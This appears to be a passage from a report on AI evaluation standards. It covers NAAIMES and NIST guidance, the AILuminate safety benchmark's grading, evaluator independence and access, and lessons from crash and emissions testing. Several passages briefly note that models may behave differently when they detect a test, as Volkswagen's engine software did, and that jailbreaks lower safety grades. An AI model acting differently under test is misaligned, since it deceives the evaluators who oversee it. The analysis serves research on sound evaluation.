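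NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. Under this guidance, evaluators should first decide why they are testing, then define the "construct", the ability they want to measure, and justify their choice of test as a measure of it. The equivalent in car safety would be justifying a crash test's proxy measure before running the test.

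Much of the rest concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a task because the instructions were badly worded, so evaluators try different wordings and settings. If they try 20 versions on the same questions and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into a handful for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

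The split removes one error but increases the margin of error, because the final run uses fewer questions. With 500 questions, a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. If the evaluator keeps back only 100 for the final run, the margin grows to about 10 points, which could hide a real difference between two models. The network acknowledges that the split percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

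The network warns that evaluators who automate grading tend to choose things that a computer can grade, and may end up "unintentionally privileging proxy measures" over what they wanted to know. Many evaluators now use one language model to grade another's answers, and the network advises them to check a sample of those grades against human judgments. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that evaluators cannot rule this out just because a model never mentions being tested.

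One recommendation gives developers a small, probably unintended, influence over independent results. Under it, evaluators would check that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigate large discrepancies. This is meant to catch degraded versions of a model, which hosting companies sometimes serve, for example by using less precise numbers to save money. The check is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when a result disagrees with the developer's will more often correct errors that move results away from the developer's score than errors that move them towards it.

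The document has no thresholds, and the network chose not to cover how to interpret results. It also left out tests of safeguards, of AI agents that carry out long tasks, of how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do, and of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. This first international agreement therefore omits many of the tests that matter most for safety and covers the part of the field where agreement was easiest. The institutes chose simpler tests because new evaluators are likely to start there, and they plan to turn to agents next.

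The guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the network was still citing the version CAISI released for public comment early in the year. NIST, rather than developers, decides what goes into the text, but NIST (2026) describes CAISI as working "in close concert with industry" and says it will use the network to advocate for US interests.

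A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, addresses a confusion that affects almost every published score, between a model's accuracy on a test's own questions (benchmark accuracy) and its accuracy on similar questions the test might have included (generalized accuracy). Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers each time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80% with almost no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy has a margin of about 5.5 points either way. An evaluator who reports the first as the second implies that a repeatable result is also representative of similar questions. NIST shows that the two measures need different statistical methods.

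### AILuminate, part by part

MLCommons has more than 125 member organisations and takes part in work on ISO's 42119 series. It sees its role as turning the broad objectives of such standards into precise measures. Its AILuminate benchmark is AI's closest equivalent to a crash test with a star rating. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0, which covers chatbots and similar products.

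MLCommons chose 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass harm, suicide, defamation, privacy and bad advice on health or money. For each category, it collected prompts that might lead a product to give a harmful answer. It keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret and gives developers a separate practice set. The tester sends each prompt once, with no follow-up. An automated system that combines several language models then checks each answer against a written assessment standard.

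The grade depends on the share of answers that violate the standard. For most grades, MLCommons compares this share with that of a reference system, a composite of small models that anyone can download.

| Grade | Violating answers | If the reference system violates in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share | Below 2% |
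| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times its share | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times its share | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times its share | Above 12% |

A product's grade depends heavily on the reference. With the illustrative 4% reference, a product that violates in 1.5% of cases is Very Good. If MLCommons switched to a safer reference that violates in 2% of cases, the same product would be only Good. Relative grades are practical because nobody knows what share of harmful answers is acceptable, and the scale can tighten as models improve. But they tie the threshold to what developers have already built, much as the new oximeter standard does. "Good" means about as safe as a small free model, and a buyer could easily take it to mean safe enough.

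The judge's errors matter most for the top grade. A product can give at most 11 violating answers out of 12,000 and still be Excellent. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers would flag about 60 from a product with no violations, which would then miss the top grade. For lower grades, errors matter less if they affect the product and the reference equally, but otherwise they can change the grade. Suppose the judge catches all of the reference's violations but misses a quarter of those by a product that phrases harmful advice politely. A true violation rate of 2.4% would be measured as 1.8%, moving the product from Good to Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues list the judge's uncertainty and the single-prompt format among the benchmark's limitations.

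Developers had a chance to influence all of these choices. According to MLCommons, the speakers who presented the benchmark at its launch included staff from Meta and NVIDIA, as well as people from smaller firms and a research institute of the UL group. The Meta and NVIDIA speakers also co-wrote the paper. Influence over the list of hazards would help a developer most, since a harm missing from the list cannot lower anyone's grade. A developer whose model is part of the reference also helps set the standard used for grading. The official prompts are better protected because they are secret, but a firm that trains on the practice set can still improve more on that style of question than on others.

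Developers had an opportunity to influence the test, but nothing in the published account shows one obtaining a shorter list or an easier threshold. The open process that Ghosh and colleagues describe also included participants from several fields. Engineers with no stake in the outcome might also have chosen single prompts and an automated judge, because both make the test cheap enough to run on many products.

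A model's grade depends heavily on the test conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading models earned Good or Very Good grades in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. A company worried about its ordinary customers can reasonably use the standard grade as a guide, but that grade is a poor guide to what a determined person could get out of the same product.

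MLCommons compares its work with NCAP, the car-rating programme, and points out that the share of cars with five stars in a large market rose from almost none to over 86%. This is good evidence that manufacturers respond to ratings, but not that injuries fell. NHTSA also set its own thresholds, while MLCommons sets them in a consortium that AI developers can join.

### Outside experts and evaluators

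Another attempt at consensus, a project called Evals-Consensus, avoids committee votes. It published its first guidance in June 2026 after a public consultation and a Delphi process, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). In a Delphi process, experts rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and rate the proposals again. Because they rate separately, a firm with a large delegation or a persuasive engineer has less influence than it would in a committee. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Like most of the others, it recommends practices but doesn't set a passing score.

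The weak point of a Delphi process is the list that the experts start from. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 paper on how to report evaluations, includes a systematic review of testing practices that fed into a Delphi study on consensus standards, apparently this one. Two reviewers worked on each step, but the paper says its reliance on highly cited work may have left out newer or marginal views. Much of the highly cited work comes from people who already build or study these models. Whoever compiles the list therefore has some of the advantage that a proposer gets at ISO by supplying the first draft.

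David Manheim, the head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, discussed failures that such guidance might prevent in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. They include unclear reports, training to the test, and tests so easy that they no longer distinguish between current models. Better documentation would help most with unclear reports, since a firm can fully document a test that is too easy.

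Independent evaluators have begun to write rules about the conditions they work under. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include the research organisations METR, RAND and Transluce, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

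In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also want developers not to own or govern evaluators, give them significant other business, or make any payment depend on the findings. These conditions are stricter than those for the European testing services that supervised carmakers' emissions tests. However, they still seem to let a developer choose its evaluator and pay an ordinary fee, which would give an evaluator who wants another contract a reason to be lenient.

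Access is the more basic problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and crash it. An AI evaluator can also buy access to a chatbot, but the developer can withdraw that access, and it isn't enough for many rigorous audits.

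### Laws that refer to these documents

The AI Act relies on consensus standards most directly, through the presumption of conformity. For EN 18286, that presumption mainly concerns Article 17, on quality management.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU has a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. Its safety chapter comes closer to regulating the test itself. As the government network notes, the code requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity, which the European emissions test lacked for two decades, means that test results carry over to real conditions. The code does not specify how much evidence of external validity is enough. The Commission has also appointed a panel of independent scientists to help it assess these models.

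California took a looser approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not tell them which standards to adopt. It also gives some legal weight to practices that developers may have agreed on among themselves, for instance in the Frontier Model Forum.

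California and dozens of countries now want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If auditors used the documents available in December 2026 as their standard, they would mostly check whether a firm had planned, recorded and reported its tests properly. The firm itself would still have chosen most of the tests and decided which results were good enough.

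## Does the historical record apply to AI?

People who cite older industries as a warning about AI evaluation are making an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Firms supplied or shaped important parts of the safety tests for their own products.
2. Their involvement often made those tests narrower or easier than real use required.
3. Standards bodies are writing AI evaluation standards under similar conditions.
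4. AI tests will therefore tend to have similar faults, unless something offsets the firms' influence.

### How much the old cases support

Firms supplied parts of past tests. General Motors developed the main crash dummy, car industry engineers devised the roof test, and European carmakers measured their own cars' road loads. It is much harder to show that this involvement made the tests worse, because many tests were too narrow regardless of who wrote them. The FTC made the smoking-machine test official, and FDA thought two people with dark skin were enough to check an oximeter. The insurers' institute that introduced the small overlap crash test rated only one side of the car until 2017. Narrow tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, which appeals to government laboratories as much as to manufacturers.

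Lenient choices are better evidence of industry influence. NHTSA chose the carmakers' head-injury limits for infants over its own lower ones. After carmakers asked for a looser limit, the EU set its first on-road emissions limit for diesel cars well above the level the Commission had proposed. Many other tests left no record of a stricter alternative.

These cases are also well known because something went wrong. Suppose industry committees had written 1,000 safety tests and 30 of them were badly flawed. Historians would study the 30 scandals, and nobody would write about the other 970 tests. The known failures show how industry influence can weaken a test, but not how often it does. Cheit's comparison of public and private safety rules avoids some of this bias, but it covers only four hazards.

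Flawed tests can still do a lot of good. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an NHTSA estimate that safer vehicles saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Crash tests account for only part of that total, but even a part would be large. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, some of whom work for AI developers, think testing succeeded in older fields because it tracked real risks and because people kept revising what they measured. Car safety at first meant preventing drivers' mistakes, then expanded to include protecting occupants in a crash, and later pedestrians and cyclists.

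A more modest version of the argument holds despite these objections. Safety tests usually do not cover all real-world use, and firms that help write them sometimes get easier requirements, especially when the evidence is too uncertain for outsiders to prove the firms wrong.

### Where AI differs from cars and medical devices

AI developers can influence their tests in many ways, since they sit in the consortia, supply drafts and often control what outside evaluators can examine. But AI is a different product from cars and medical devices, and some of the differences strengthen the warning from those industries' history.

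*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres an hour to withstand a slower one, because they understand how speed and structure produce the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does, so a good score on one set of prompts guarantees little about the model's score on another.

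Researchers tested 11 models on 160 harmful requests from a published safety benchmark, writing each request in 20 slightly different ways, for example by changing the capital letters or punctuation. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20. The models were fairly small and much weaker than the best ones of 2026. Another language model graded the answers, so some of the variation may come from the grader. Still, every version of a request was equally harmful, so the variation is a concern, just as it would be if a crash test's result depended on the colour of the car's paint.

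The contrast with cars is less sharp than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. A car built for a violent crash may be too stiff for a milder one, and the Toyota RAV4 protected its driver much better than its passenger. But engineers could usually trace such a surprise to a particular part of the car, while AI evaluators often can't find the cause of a bad answer. Without a theory that connects test results to performance in use, evaluators need many more measurements to find out what a test has missed, and developers hold most of the data.

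Medical software may be a closer precedent than cars because its standards, like those for AI, prescribe how firms should work instead of measuring the product. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

AI products change much faster than any of the older ones. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, note that in less than a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. An audit standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the product could do after those changes. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a Californian bill that would have placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model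 that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with considerably less computing. At that pace, an AI test that took 13 years to replace, as Europe's driving cycle did, would be useless for most of the time it was in force.

AI tests are fairly cheap to run and revise. Evaluators don't have to wreck a car or draw blood from volunteers, and they can replace a bad question in a day. Costs have risen steeply, though. Older language tests ran on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues report that when researchers ran HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022, the commercial models cost $38,000 in fees and the open ones took 20,000 hours on specialised chips. The fees would have been higher if Anthropic and Microsoft had not let the researchers use their models for free. Tests are also easy to revise mainly while they are informal. Once a test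 is part of a standard or a law, a committee or a legislature has to agree to change it, however little the new version costs to run.

Low costs also mean that developers don't control which tests exist. Universities, governments and charities publish AI benchmarks without asking permission. But a firm that can't shape a test can still choose which results to advertise. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that firms can choose strategically because people agree so little about which evaluations suit which purpose. Suppose ten equally good models take 20 tests, and luck decides the order. Each model will come first in two tests on average, and each developer can truthfully advertise its wins. A carmaker can't do this with a legally required crash test, because every car has to pass the same one. A common AI test would remove this freedom, but it would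 also give every developer a strong reason to influence it.

Control over access is the developers' biggest advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Carmakers had no such power over the insurers' crash tests.

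AI developers therefore seem to have less control than carmakers had over which tests exist, but more control over what testers can see. AI evaluations are likely to have similar faults, but more of them will probably come from selective reporting and missing evidence than from lenient thresholds, because few AI standards set a threshold that could be weakened.

### Private committees, voluntary groups and standing boards

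Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards to government regulation even though firms can capture them, because firms influence governments too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. That figure doesn't show how often the lobbying succeeded, but NHTSA kept relaxing its air bag rule in response to carmakers' comments, which supports their point. But a public agency can also change its mind against the industry's wishes, as NHTSA did in 2009 when it required roof tests on both sides of the car.

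Mueller and Yoo add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and firms that build applications on other companies' models have competing interests, which makes it harder for one group to dominate a committee. This is a safeguard when a proposed test favours one kind of firm, but it helps much less when all of them would benefit from leaving the same harm out of the test.

Mueller and Yoo's explanation of why firms would accept demanding private standards is less convincing. They argue that firms will accept them for fear that the government will otherwise step in. Cheit did find that this fear can make private standards stricter. But Mueller and Yoo also recommend private standards because these standards require less from the government at a time of growing political hostility to federal agencies. Firms have little reason to fear intervention by an agency that is losing money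 and staff.

Voluntary cooperation has a better record in some industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, using incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. They concluded that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both, and they see a similar role for groups of AI developers such as the Frontier Model Forum.

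Those industries had two advantages that AI may lack. As Manheim and colleagues point out, a safety failure at an airline or a nuclear plant is also a business failure, so firms want to know about their own weaknesses. An AI developer can lose much less from a harm that nobody traces to its model. Aviation and nuclear power also have strict testing before a product enters service, according to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. The voluntary groups therefore supplemented demanding government rules.

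Microsoft had asked independent experts for case studies of those two industries and six other fields: cybersecurity, bank stress tests, genome editing, nanoscience, medical devices and pharmaceuticals. In its summary, Microsoft notes that strict tests before sale give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. It favours flexible rules for technologies with many uses, because the risks are easier to assess once someone has chosen a use. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from flexible rules, but Stanovsky and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. They distrust benchmarks so much that they would regulate each application instead, and require human oversight where the stakes are high.

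The case studies also show the risk of leaving the first version of a test to whoever happens to take part. Experts from all eight fields agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The American crash test still uses a head injury measure from the early 1970s. Mueller and Yoo see a related danger in standardising too early, citing the Open Systems Interconnection project, an official plan for computer networks. Its designers worked out the whole architecture in advance, and it lost to the simpler internet protocols, which engineers had already shown to work. Since nobody yet knows which AI tests predict safe use, a committee would be wise to label its early tests as provisional.

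Manheim and colleagues would prefer a permanent, independent board that keeps updating the standards for AI audits. They compare it to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules for American company accounts and routinely advises on new problems. Such a board could respond to a new kind of model without waiting for a committee's next revision. It could also require auditors to examine how a company works as well as its products, for instance by asking staff whether they can safely report a danger.

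The board's independence would depend on its funding and governance, which the proposal leaves to a coalition of developers, auditors and public authorities. The proposal acknowledges that a board would not by itself end industry capture. The board's power to give advice on new problems also needs safeguards, since two volunteers misused a similar power in the Hydrolevel case.

Abdu and Jacobs doubt that better standards bodies would solve the main problem. They argue that in other fields people agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it, but in AI the tests come first and replace the agreement. Describing these tests in the language of standards makes them look neutral and gives the people who write them an authority that no public process has granted. People who know how to build a model can then pass for experts on child safety or elections. Making AI evaluations more like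 standards would not solve this, because someone would still have made political choices about which harms count. Abdu and Jacobs want the public to debate the goals before anyone writes the tests.

In older fields, tests sometimes came before regulation. Researchers drew the head-injury curve more than a decade before the United States had a legal limit based on it, and NHTSA wrote a loosely specified research dummy into law. But a public agency then had to publish its proposal, answer objections and defend the result in court. AI evaluations mostly lack that stage.

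Abdu and Jacobs also criticise an argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was much less developed than that for aircraft and cars, and he asked for funding for measurement. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation in favour of more technical research. Amodei was right about the science, but waiting for it to develop would weaken firms' incentive to help build good tests, as in the dispute over the air bag dummy.

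### What the remedies would need

Data on how AI systems perform in use would probably help most, because they can expose a bad test no matter who wrote it. Hip registries and drivers' fuel records exposed bad tests of hip implants and cars. Weidinger and colleagues give another example, the American reporting system for vaccine side effects, which helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination. Health officials then issued a warning and adjusted the dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

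Such data are especially valuable for rare harms. Suppose one ordinary chatbot conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm. A test of 12,000 such conversations would find no case about nine times in ten, while a product with 100 million conversations a week would produce about 1,000 cases. For outsiders to learn from these cases, developers would have to report serious incidents in a common format while protecting users' privacy. They would also have to report the number of conversations, so that anyone could calculate each model's incident rate. Even then, many harms would go unreported. A patient with a failing hip implant goes back to a surgeon, but someone who followed bad advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad.

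Independent evaluators also need income that doesn't depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, though not from all of these restrictions. Insurers could fund evaluators, as they fund American crash ratings. But an insurer has a reason to pay for tests only if it expects to pay for accidents, and some insurers are asking to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on those requests quickly and to require the AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for these risks.

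Money can't replace access, so even a well-funded auditor currently has to take some of a developer's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the developer, but the top two levels aren't technically feasible yet.

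Auditors must also be free to report failures. Manheim and colleagues think auditors should report even those the developer fixes before release, because otherwise an audit becomes another stage of product development, much like carmakers' rehearsals for Europe's on-road emissions test.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it can also make some scores a worse guide to how well products serve users. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* describes a simulation in which six developers compete for users and investment over 40 rounds, while an evaluator scores them on 13 benchmarks. Language models made the decisions for the developers, the investors and a regulator in some runs, and fixed rules did in others. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the published score with how well the products served the users whose needs the benchmark matched most closely.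 In the runs with language models, moving from public to secret questions narrowed the gap between the two on ten benchmarks but widened it on three, including those for clinical and legal reasoning.

The gap could widen because the secret questions rewarded a different mix of skills. Suppose a model's ability is 0.5 in medical knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning. The public questions in a clinical test depend 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, while the secret ones depend equally on both:

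public score = 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.605

secret score = 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.650

The model appears better at clinical work even though it has not changed. When the researchers gave the secret questions the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. They chose the mixes and offer the results as hypotheses, so real benchmarks may not have a ten-to-three split, but the arithmetic applies to any test. An evaluator who keeps questions secret must check that they measure what they are publicly described as measuring, and someone independent must be able to verify this.

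The questions must also be kept secret from the developers. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the benchmark's questions and many of the answers without outsiders knowing. Even a firm that never trains on such questions can use them to choose which version of a model to release.

Review dates are easier to arrange, but they are useful only if the firm loses something when the date passes. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a major change to the model. This is stricter than ISO's review dates, since an ISO committee can confirm an old test unchanged. The firm's certificate should lapse while its legal duty continues, so that the firm has a reason to want the new test quickly.

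Mueller and Yoo suggest that committees require consensus within each group of participants. In their example, civil society makes up 15% of the participants in a standards body, and most of them object to a proposal. The other 85% can still adopt it under the usual definition of consensus, but not if each group must reach consensus. But this rule would also give developers a veto, and they may be content to have no standard at all. It would therefore work best with a fallback that developers like less, such as a stricter test that the government imposes if the committee misses its deadline. Civil society groups would also need money to pay their own experts, because large companies employ people to work on standards full-time.
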